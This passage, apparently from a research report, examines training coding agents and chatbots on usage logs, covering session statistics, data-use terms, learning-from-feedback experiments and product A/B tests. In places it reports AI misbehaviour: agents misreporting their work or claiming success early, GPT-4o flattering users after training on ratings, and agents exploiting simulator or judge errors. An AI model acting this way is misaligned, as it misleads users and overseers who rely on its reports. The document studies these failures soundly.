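Li, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, in several ways to find out which parts matter. The scores are averages across competitive programming problems, the same problems with the requirements spread over a conversation, and SWE-Together:

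| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before this training | 21.0 |
| Full AutoInteract | 34.0 |
| Without the user models learned from real sessions | 32.0 |
| Without conversations (each task as a single request) | 28.2 |
| Without running tests when selecting tasks | 25.0 |

Removing the user models reduces the 13-point gain by 2 points, while removing the tests reduces it by 9. Even the 2-point difference looks uncertain. The version without user models did 3.3 points worse on the single-request programming problems but only 0.5 points worse when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually, where realistic users should matter most. On SWE-Together, it reached the required average score on 14 of the 109 tasks, down from 18 with the user models.

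Practising on conversations seems valuable. RL on the original single-request tasks lowered the larger Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on SWE-Together from 34.9% to 27.1%, while AutoInteract raised it to 38.5%. But the version without learned user models also practised on conversations, with a simulated user that followed fixed instructions. The logs improved the simulated conversations only slightly, at least for this small model and this way of using logs. A company with millions of sessions might build a better simulator, but it would have to beat fixed instructions based on a reasonable guess at how users behave.

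The tests had a large effect in AutoInteract, while a loose check was good enough in *SERA*, because the checks served different purposes. A model can still learn how to find its way around a repository by copying a partly wrong session. In AutoInteract, the tests determine which tasks are solvable and how hard they are, and a language model that judges this by reading the answers can miss invalid tasks.

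### Predicting the computer and serving the current model

A learned model of the environment would predict what the terminal would have printed if the agent had gone back to the older library. Language models can already do something similar for small changes. To test whether models can spot cheating, Li, Jin and colleagues inserted dishonest commands into 128 agent sessions and used a language model to rewrite the later outputs that these commands would have changed. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed.

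Training an agent on such predictions is riskier. A simulator that gets each output right 99% of the time gets 100 outputs in a row right only 37% of the time. RL would also push the agent to exploit any simulator mistakes that increased its reward.

Training on the current model's own sessions avoids the reweighting problem, because every ratio in the formula is then 1. Li, Liu and colleagues do this in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers). They run the production version of KCoder in a training mode that switches off its background calls. The training system generates each response itself from the exact prompt, and the result is scored by tests hidden from the agent. In an early run, the average reward rose from 0.463 to 0.680 within ten training steps.

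Cursor trains on its current model's sessions with real users, so users' corrections address the current agent's mistakes, much as in DAgger. But each session is still a single attempt with an inferred score.

### What a developer cannot copy

Users are hard to simulate, even with good records. Li, Jin and colleagues cite evidence that language models simulating users tend to be unusually cooperative and well organised, and that models that are better assistants can be worse at simulating users. An agent trained with such simulated users gets little practice with people who leave out necessary details, such as a refund code, and then blame the agent.

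Private systems are another obstacle. A developer can copy a repository quite easily, but not an accounting system that a customer has modified for 15 years. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often make hasty, buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Training agents on the original site may not be possible either. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site.

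Irreversible actions are the hardest case. If an agent emails 4,000 customers about a refund they aren't owed, nobody can take the emails back. A sandbox can intercept the emails, but it can't reproduce the customers' reactions. In the sandboxes of Li, Liu and colleagues, the agent has the most permissive settings and never has to ask for approval, so it gets no practice with a user who refuses. The logs of a product that asks for approval do contain refusals, which are among the records a developer would find hardest to replace. But the logs cover only actions the agent proposed, and a user who clicks "approve" without reading leaves a misleading record.

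## What logs of agent use contain and which may be trained on

How much a company can learn from refusals, corrections and finished long tasks depends on how often its logs contain them. In 2026, several research groups published studies of real agent sessions, mostly about programming.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe the collection behind AutoInteract's simulated users. Their sessions come from public GitHub repositories whose developers installed Entire.io, a tool that saves the full transcript of each session and links it to the code the developer then commits to the project. The collection has grown a lot since the first release of *SWE-chat* in April:

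| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| Tool calls | 355,000 | 2 million |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Agent-written code that survives into commits | 44% | 59% |
| Turns in which users push back or interrupt | 44% | 50% |

Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69% over the same five months, so the rise in surviving code doesn't show that agents improved by 15 points.

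Agents rarely ask questions. *SWE-chat: Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while the project's website gives 3.4%. The logs therefore contain few examples of an agent asking at the right moment. A developer who wants to train that skill has to infer from users' later complaints when the agent should have asked.

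The largest study, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), sampled 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million people in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The abstract gives a total of 95 trillion tokens, but the paper's breakdown adds up to about 45 trillion. The data include timings, token counts, tool names and whether each tool call succeeded, but no prompts, code or model outputs. They are good evidence of how long sessions last, but they reveal almost nothing about the quality of the work.

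### How long the sessions are

The median Copilot session has 3 user prompts and 15 model calls, and lasts 4.2 minutes. At the 90th percentile, a session has 15 prompts and 100 model calls, and lasts almost three hours. The user is idle for about 80% of a typical session with several prompts.

The length of a turn, meaning the time an agent works after a single prompt, is a better measure of how much it does alone. In the Copilot data the median turn is 63 seconds, and one in ten takes more than 6.5 minutes. Claude Code's turns in SWE-chat are shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand reaches 55 minutes. If the other agents behave similarly, the 229,000 prompts in SWE-chat led to only about 230 turns of 55 minutes or more.

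A company with Copilot's traffic has far more long sessions to choose from. In one week, a tenth of the sampled sessions, or 1.35 million, had about 100 or more model calls each. In 7.8% of sessions, the conversation grew so long that the harness had to summarise it, and these sessions account for 44% of all tokens.

But a long session isn't necessarily a long-horizon task. A session with 100 calls and 15 prompts averages only about seven calls per request, so the user is steering throughout. A long turn can also mean that the agent is stuck. Liu and colleagues classify 9% of turns as loops of failures and retries, with a median of 36 model calls, compared with 9 for turns spent mostly reading code. A developer who picked the longest turns for SFT would collect many examples of an agent failing repeatedly. Those turns are more useful for finding weaknesses that new environments could target.

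Agents that work without an open editor run longer. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) covers 7,581 pull requests by Copilot's cloud agent, which starts work on GitHub's servers when a developer assigns it an issue, such as a bug report. The requests date from August to November 2025 and come from repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The agent's first attempt took a median of 15 minutes, and it worked for under 33 minutes in total on three quarters of the requests.

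These figures measure how long the agent ran, whereas METR measures tasks by how long they take a human. An agent may do in 15 minutes what takes a programmer several hours, so some of these runs are probably long-horizon tasks, but running time alone can't establish how many.

### How often the outcome is visible

Developers gave the cloud agent no further instructions on 58% of the pull requests. On the other 42%, the median number of exchanges was two. Developers merged 62% of the requests that got no further instructions, and they added their own commits to 38% of those they merged. That leaves about 1,700 requests, or 22% of the total, that the agent completed alone and a developer merged unchanged. Sohail and colleagues read two of these closely, and both were typo fixes.

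Whether a developer merged an agent's pull request can be a misleading score for RL, because developers sometimes close requests that contain useful work and merge ones that contain mistakes. One developer closed the agent's pull request and opened a new one that contained all of the agent's commits plus one more. The log would record a failure even though the developer used the work. Another developer closed a request after colleagues concluded that the software package it concerned was obsolete. A third assigned the same issue to Copilot three times, and merged the last attempt after again correcting a naming mistake that all three had made.

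A session may also cover only part of a task. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of public logs from GitHub's cloud agents, about 44% of sessions began with a comment, a review or a request for fixes on a pull request. The outcome of one session often appears in the next, so a company has to link the sessions before scoring them.

Sessions in an editor or terminal usually don't end in a merge decision. Baumann and colleagues instead check which of the agent's lines reach a commit, but they could match lines to sessions unambiguously in only 48% of cases. Their data also omit many of the worst failures, because Entire.io doesn't save a session if the user abandons all of the agent's work. If such sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. The company that runs the agent can see abandoned sessions, but it has to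 guess whether the user gave up, solved the problem another way or took a break.

Even when a user complains, the log seldom records the outcome. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The log shows a resolution in only 9.3% of them. In most of the rest, a company can tell that something went wrong but not whether the agent eventually fixed it.

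### User reactions as a score

User pushback, which occurs in half of all turns, is an imperfect grade of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues also count messages in which the user changes the requirements halfway through, which may not be the agent's fault. The most common type of user, in 39% of sessions, is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and asks for many exact adjustments. A model judge gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success, so many sessions with frequent corrections evidently turn out fairly well.

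Labelling the reactions adds more noise. Two people agreed 94% of the time on whether a message was pushback, but the inexpensive model that labelled the whole collection matched the human answer only 79% of the time. If the model's mistakes are equally common in both directions, they shrink the measured difference between a good agent and a bad one to 58% of its true size (0.79 − 0.21). A developer would then need about three times as many labels for the same precision, since 1/0.58² is about 3. Judging whole sessions is harder. The two people's success ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

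Tang and colleagues had similar trouble. Their first pass with a language model found 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them because the conversation didn't support the claim. In some of the rejected episodes, the first pass had flagged agent behaviour that the user hadn't objected to. Large companies can pay for better judges, and random errors average out over millions of sessions, but consistent errors remain. An agent trained on such a judge's scores would learn the judge's preferences.

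Tang and colleagues sort the episodes in which users complained into overlapping categories. In 38% of them the agent broke an explicit instruction, in 27% it misread what the user wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Only 18% involved faulty code. An agent trained on reactions in logs would therefore learn mostly to follow instructions and interpret requests, and less to write correct programs. Following instructions and interpreting requests improve the agent's fit to the user, but on a long task they are also part of capability. Because agents sometimes misreport their work, a company can't use an agent's own closing message as a score.

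Some users reject the agent's code by deleting it without comment. Line-by-line records capture these deletions, which seem to be fairly reliable evidence of rejection. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

Survival is much weaker evidence that code is good. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% when the user and the agent both contributed. But an automated scanner found 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line in the nearly all-agent commits. The most likely explanation is that users who leave everything to the agent also check less. A company that rewarded survival alone would partly reward the agent for working with inattentive users.

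### Who the users are

SWE-chat's 589 users are open-source programmers who chose to publish their sessions, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Any lab can download the data, so it gives no company an advantage. The collection equals about 0.13% of one week of the Copilot sample.

Copilot's users are more varied, though the study covers only the United States. About 42% mostly have the agent read and search code, and 30% use it for a full cycle of reading, editing and testing. Another 9% delegate long runs, with a median of 20 tool calls per turn. The median person had two sessions that week, and one in ten had eight or more. So a company with millions of accounts may get most of its long runs from a fairly small group, whose projects and habits would then shape what the model learns.

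The Copilot logs also mix calls to at least 27 models, the most used of which handled 24% of the calls. For any one of these models, at least three quarters of the calls came from other models and are therefore off-policy. A developer could still take task ideas from the logs, but reweighting long sessions from a different model would leave very little usable data.

Office work produces logs on a similar scale. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers 13.9 million Microsoft 365 sessions from late June to early August 2026, across research, general assistance, coding and chat. The outcomes of office work are probably harder to see in logs, because a memo has no test suite and people seldom record which of its sentences they kept.

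### Whose data a developer may use

A company can't train on everything it records. What it may use depends mainly on the type of account. Personal users have a setting to control whether their data is used for training, while a contract usually decides this for business accounts.

GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic each let users of personal accounts choose whether the company may train on their data, although GitHub may do so unless the user opts out. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, this choice covers Claude Code when used through a personal plan.

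Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 ruled out training on content from business plans and the API, through which other companies build products on a model. OpenAI excluded such content unless the customer opted in. A customer's contract can differ from the standard terms, and companies revise those terms, as GitHub did for individual users.

The same coding agent can therefore produce some logs that a company may train on and others that it may not. If the programmer at the online shop runs Claude Code on her own subscription with the setting on, Anthropic may train on the checkout session. If her employer pays through a business plan with terms like those of 2025, Anthropic may not. If she uses another company's agent built on the API, that company may hold the fullest record of the session, and what it can do with the record depends on its terms with her. What Cursor may do with its customers'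 data is already in dispute.

These rules reduce the amount of data, which may not matter much, and also change its mix, which probably matters more. If they removed three quarters of a log at random, the share of requests of an unseen kind would double in the 1/j² example of rare requests, and rise by only about 26% with the heavier 1/j^1.2 tail. But the removal isn't random. Business accounts are the likely source of large private codebases, modified accounting systems and approval procedures involving several people, and more sessions from hobbyists and freelancers would do little to replace them. A developer who wants such material has to persuade businesses to share it, pay specialists who know the work, or build a copy of the workplace.

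## Experiments that train language models on chatbot logs

The companies with the largest chatbot logs publish little about what training on them achieves. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who train small models on chats people agreed to share. These chats are mostly short and involve no tools, so they are a poor substitute for agent sessions. But they let researchers measure what a model gains from users' reactions. The most useful experiments compare a model trained with the reactions to one trained on the same requests without them.

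### From BlenderBot to WildChat

Researchers were training chatbots on conversations with users before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Braden Hancock, Jason Weston and colleagues built a chatbot that extracted new training examples from its own conversations. In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website to improve the model using visitors' conversations and ratings.

Large public logs followed. WildChat contains more than a million conversations from people who shared them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots.

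Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% moved on to a new request. In another 27%, the user tried again with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and in 5% the user tried again without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a company that wants to learn from chats has to rely mostly on complaints and second attempts.

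WildChat may not closely resemble other chat logs. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven chat collections a conversation came from. With the chatbot's answers hidden, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In separate tests on pairs of collections, matching the collections for topic, purpose and length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. A result from WildChat may therefore not hold for another company's chats, let alone for sessions with a coding agent.

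### Rewriting answers after a complaint

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They kept WildChat's user messages but had Llama write new answers, so that it wouldn't learn from ChatGPT's. When a user's follow-up showed dissatisfaction, Llama revised its answer in response. They then trained the model on pairs of revised and original answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

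The second method doesn't need a follow-up message from the user. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

In the control for the first method, Llama wrote a new answer without seeing the follow-up or its earlier answer. In the control for the second, the reward model scored the answers without the profile. The table's WildChat column gives the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to ChatGPT's originals. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard tests in which a model judges answers to user-style questions.

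| Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, no follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers revised with the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Ranked answers, no user profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Ranked answers, with user profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the users' reactions. On WildChat, the first method gained 19.5 points, and the control, which did not use them, gained 13.8. On the two standard tests, the follow-ups added only 0.5 and 1.2 points to gains of about 14 and 29. The profiles helped on WildChat but made almost no difference elsewhere, as one would expect of information about individual tastes.

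The logs may still be useful, because the control was also trained on real users' requests. The result suggests that the requests contributed more than the complaints. A company can collect realistic requests without a huge user base, and in the same project, conversations from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount of data from 10.

The complaints also needed heavy filtering. The first method gained 23.4 points on WildChat and 17.7 on the standard tests when existing reward models discarded poor rewrites, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without them.

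Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning, from an average of 26.5% to 31.8% on four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge, but this experiment used simulated users. It started with 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, from a collection in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user wrote something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model revised its solution. Chatbot users who ask for help with a maths problem can seldom find the faulty step, so this feedback is closer to expert work than to usage data. The gain is measured against the model before training, so it is unclear how much came from the hints and how much from extra practice.

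### When complaints make a model worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results from a similar experiment. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests from the logs, either from scratch or using the user's complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to copy these answers, with 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on a sample from WildBench, which has longer and more complicated ones. These are the results with WildChat logs:

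| Training examples | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that took account of the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but the worst scores of the three trained versions on the hard ones, and Vicuna fell below its starting point on WildBench. Copying GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests worked better on the hard questions. This is ordinary distillation (training on another model's outputs), which needs no complaints.

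Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench's requests are already specific, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first message with a vegan recipe would learn to assume, wrongly, that other people who ask for pasta want it vegan. The same habit would hurt an agent's work on a long task if it added requirements that the user never had.

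The model that picked out feedback from the logs was also unreliable. When Liu, Zhang and Choi checked it against conversations they had labelled in full, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback. Praise was an unreliable guide too, because users often praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. With both collections of logs, training the models towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

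Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the judges are at fault. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without seeing the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger judge model preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

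This is a good reason to distrust automatic comparisons of revised answers. But a revision counted as successful if it did what the user's message asked, so seeing the message was bound to help. People's verdicts on the real conversations also agreed poorly with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the revisions. Their objection probably applies less to the drop on WildBench, because its questions have no later complaint that a judge could miss.

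The paper also reports that only about 48% of complaints in real conversations contained a lesson that applied to everyone asking the same question. The rest, like the vegan request, were matters of personal taste.

### The model as its own teacher

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents SDPO, a method that uses a model's frequent ability to recognise its mistake once it sees the user's reply. The method does not involve rewriting answers. In one example, the user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

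SDPO goes through the original answer token by token and calculates the probability of each token twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's objection added to the prompt. The score for token i is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ],

where x is the conversation before the answer, y is the answer, o is the user's next message and π is the model's probability. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a 60% chance without the objection and a 6% chance with it. The score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. The word "YES" is about as likely either way, so its score is close to zero. Over many examples, the model learns to answer without the objection as it would have answered with it.

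An irrelevant follow-up has little effect. When a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the scores for the words in the email are all near zero.

SDPO could help with complaints that arrive only at the end of a long task. If "now the refunds are wrong" made an earlier edit to a rounding function look like a mistake, SDPO would discourage that edit without discouraging the rest of the session. This works only if the model can trace the complaint to its cause. The experiments don't test this on long sessions, because they use only the last five messages of each conversation.

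They trained four small open models on about 14,000 conversations, or 50,000 exchanges, from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. As a check, they also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations:

| Qwen3-8B | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
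| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six more prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, and the other two models gained 1.4 points or less on everything except creative writing. Selected logs seem to improve instruction following slightly without doing much harm elsewhere, and their effect on maths and coding could easily be zero.

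Training Qwen3-4B to copy the chatbot's replies in the logs lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2, probably because some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that is weaker on many of these tests. A company whose model has improved since it recorded its logs faces the same problem, and the logs' value would have to come from the users' reactions.

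SDPO was far better at adapting to one person's preferences, and it needed very little data. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends SDPO to address the vegan problem. Its system, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and sorts them by how widely they apply. A factual correction applies to every good answer, so it changes the model's default behaviour. A kitchen analogy is optional, so when a user requests one, a separate component learns when to suggest such refinements. A request for an unrelated poem has no effect. Li, Pan and colleagues report strong results on two tests of learning from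 feedback.

### Choosing which feedback to trust

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and TikTok, focuses on the noise in these logs. Its system, UNO, first turns each user's feedback into short rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style". The model revises its original answer to follow the rules, and the two answers form a preference pair. UNO also groups sessions with similar requests and rules.

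For each group, the model then predicts the rules from the request alone. If its predictions are close to what users wanted, UNO trains a LoRA (a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model) for that group. Before using the LoRA, UNO tests it in simulation by having the original model compare answers written with and without the extra weights, using the users' rules as criteria.

If the new version doesn't win often enough, or the predictions were far off in the first place, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic reads a draft answer and predicts what a user would object to, and the original model revises the draft.

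Wang and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, where a user simulator produces the logs by reacting to the model's answers. Across four types of task, UNO raised the scores of Qwen3-8B by 0.8 to 3.9 points and those of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 0.8 to 6.1. Ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs lowered the score in five of the eight comparisons, by up to 13.9 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data also lowered it in five, by up to 7.5 points. UNO also beat the other methods on a set of real conversations.

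UNO needs the critic because it is hard to learn new skills from logs. When users' wishes differ greatly from the model's predictions, the model can't distinguish noise from something it hasn't learned. UNO therefore trains its answering weights only on feedback that the model nearly predicted, which is safe but unlikely to teach it much. The critic recovers some of the value of the remaining feedback. With it, phi-4's score on tasks with long inputs and short outputs rose from 47.2 to 52.6, but the full system takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer, on average.

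### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure of training on user reactions is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

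OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with a mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the model's memory of earlier chats made the problem worse in some cases. Neither account includes a test of the update without the ratings, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

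The checks before release missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". Its user trials were partly measured by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had added to training, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

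More data would not have solved this, because users' preference for agreeable answers is a consistent error that doesn't average out. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users at the time. For agents, the equivalent might be a confident report that the checkout test now passes, which a busy programmer approves without checking refunds.

### Tool use and longer tasks

Most of the gains in these experiments are in preference and instruction following. The largest gain in reasoning came from simulated users who were given annotators' knowledge of the errors. SDPO's results on maths and coding with real logs ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.5. None of these experiments trains an agent to use tools.

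In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, as agents in two simulated settings. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys products in an online shop. In τ²-bench, it handles customer service requests that may require changes to a database. The agent attempted 30 tasks a day with simulated users, and each night Kongsilp trained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted. He ran this experiment 127 times, for between two weeks and a year.

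Agents that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions. One version classified polite resignation, such as thanking the agent for trying, as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of the agents that judged themselves, even though the lessons were still accurate. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few lessons.

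Over two weeks, the accuracy of the lessons predicted a run's final result better than the number of lessons did. Across 97 runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final result.

The results on τ²-bench are more worrying for long tasks. Customers in this benchmark see the conversation but not the database, so they don't know whether the agent did the job. The model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading reactions better wouldn't help, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. People who delegate hours of work are often in the same position when the agent reports back, though a programmer can at least run the tests, and a customer may find out about a refund later.

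A company could also use feedback without changing the model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that agents with frozen weights can learn from the feedback they get in their ordinary work. But most of the systems that Wang and colleagues tried for storing and retrieving past chats did worse than the model alone on most tasks.

None of these experiments tests a task that would take a skilled person hours. The WebShop lessons are three or four steps long, and Kongsilp's longest runs are long only because the model trained every night for a year.

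## Live trials in coding products

A company that runs a coding product can test a new model by giving it to a random group of users, leaving everyone else on the old one, and comparing what the two groups do. Several companies have published such A/B tests for models trained partly on usage data. Most are of code completion, and only Cursor and Google have published comparable figures for agents.

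### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

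Because showing no suggestion always scores zero, Cursor can judge a single suggestion without comparing it to other attempts at the same edit. It still needs data from the current model, so it deploys each update to users and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they used to accept 25 out of every 100 and reject 75, they would now accept 25 and reject 54. The model suits its users better, and fewer interruptions help programmers, but the figures don't show that it can write code it couldn't write before.

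### Similar gains without live rewards

GitHub improved a similar feature, Copilot's next edit suggestions, without using customers' reactions as rewards. Its first model, trained on pull requests, did worse than one with no special training. Pull requests show only the final state of the code, so the model tended not to edit unfinished code. They also contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of employees who volunteered. A small, carefully selected set of these recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective one. For RL, a large reasoning model graded the suggestions using criteria that engineers kept revising.

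I calculated the last column of this table by multiplying the other two, which assumes that the acceptance rate counts only suggestions users saw.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
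| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November releases closely resemble Cursor's. This suggests that a company can use a modest number of recordings and a good grader to teach a model when to stay silent. The products and starting points differ, though, so live rewards may still help.

GitHub still needed its customers for testing. It tried nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the May model. A company with few users would find it harder to run that many comparisons, even if it could train the same models.

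Zed, which makes a code editor, trained its Zeta2 model to imitate the edits that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet proposed for customers' requests. According to daily.dev's *Best of Zed April 2026* (2026), a digest of Zed's posts, these requests came from users who had opted in, at a rate of 250,000 to 300,000 a week. The previous model, Zeta1, learned from around 500 hand-picked examples. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that users accept Zeta2's suggestions at a 30% higher rate than Zeta1's. Zed also changed the underlying model and the context it receives, so it is unclear how much of the 30% came from the data.

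The next version, Zeta2.1, raised the acceptance rate by only 0.51% and cut explicit rejections by 4.10%, according to Zed. Zeta2 had already used the same kind of data, and Zeta2.1 also introduced a faster output format.

Augment Code, which also sells coding assistants, has published a rare breakdown of how much different improvements contribute, though from offline tests. Barry Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, claimed that learning from how programmers use their editors helped as much as doubling the model's size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data. In a later comparison by Augment Code, this method added 1.3% to the model's win rate and a better base model added 1.5%. Showing the model the programmer's recent edits added 2.6%, so usage information helped twice as much as an input to the model as it did in training.

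### The code that users leave behind

Tencent's Echo project trains its completion model on the code that users end up with. When a programmer pauses halfway through a function, for example, her editor sends CodeBuddy the code before and after the cursor. The system then tracks the text between these two blocks as she types, accepts suggestions or deletes them. When she moves to another file or changes one of the blocks, the system records the text between them as her final code.

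This text is often too long to be a useful suggestion, because she may have finished the whole function before leaving. A language model cuts it down to the part she needed when she paused, such as a single line. Dong and colleagues say this shortening doesn't change the logic. Another check removes invalid code, passwords and malicious patterns. SFT then trains the completion model to produce the shortened code from the two surrounding blocks. About one in eleven training examples is empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

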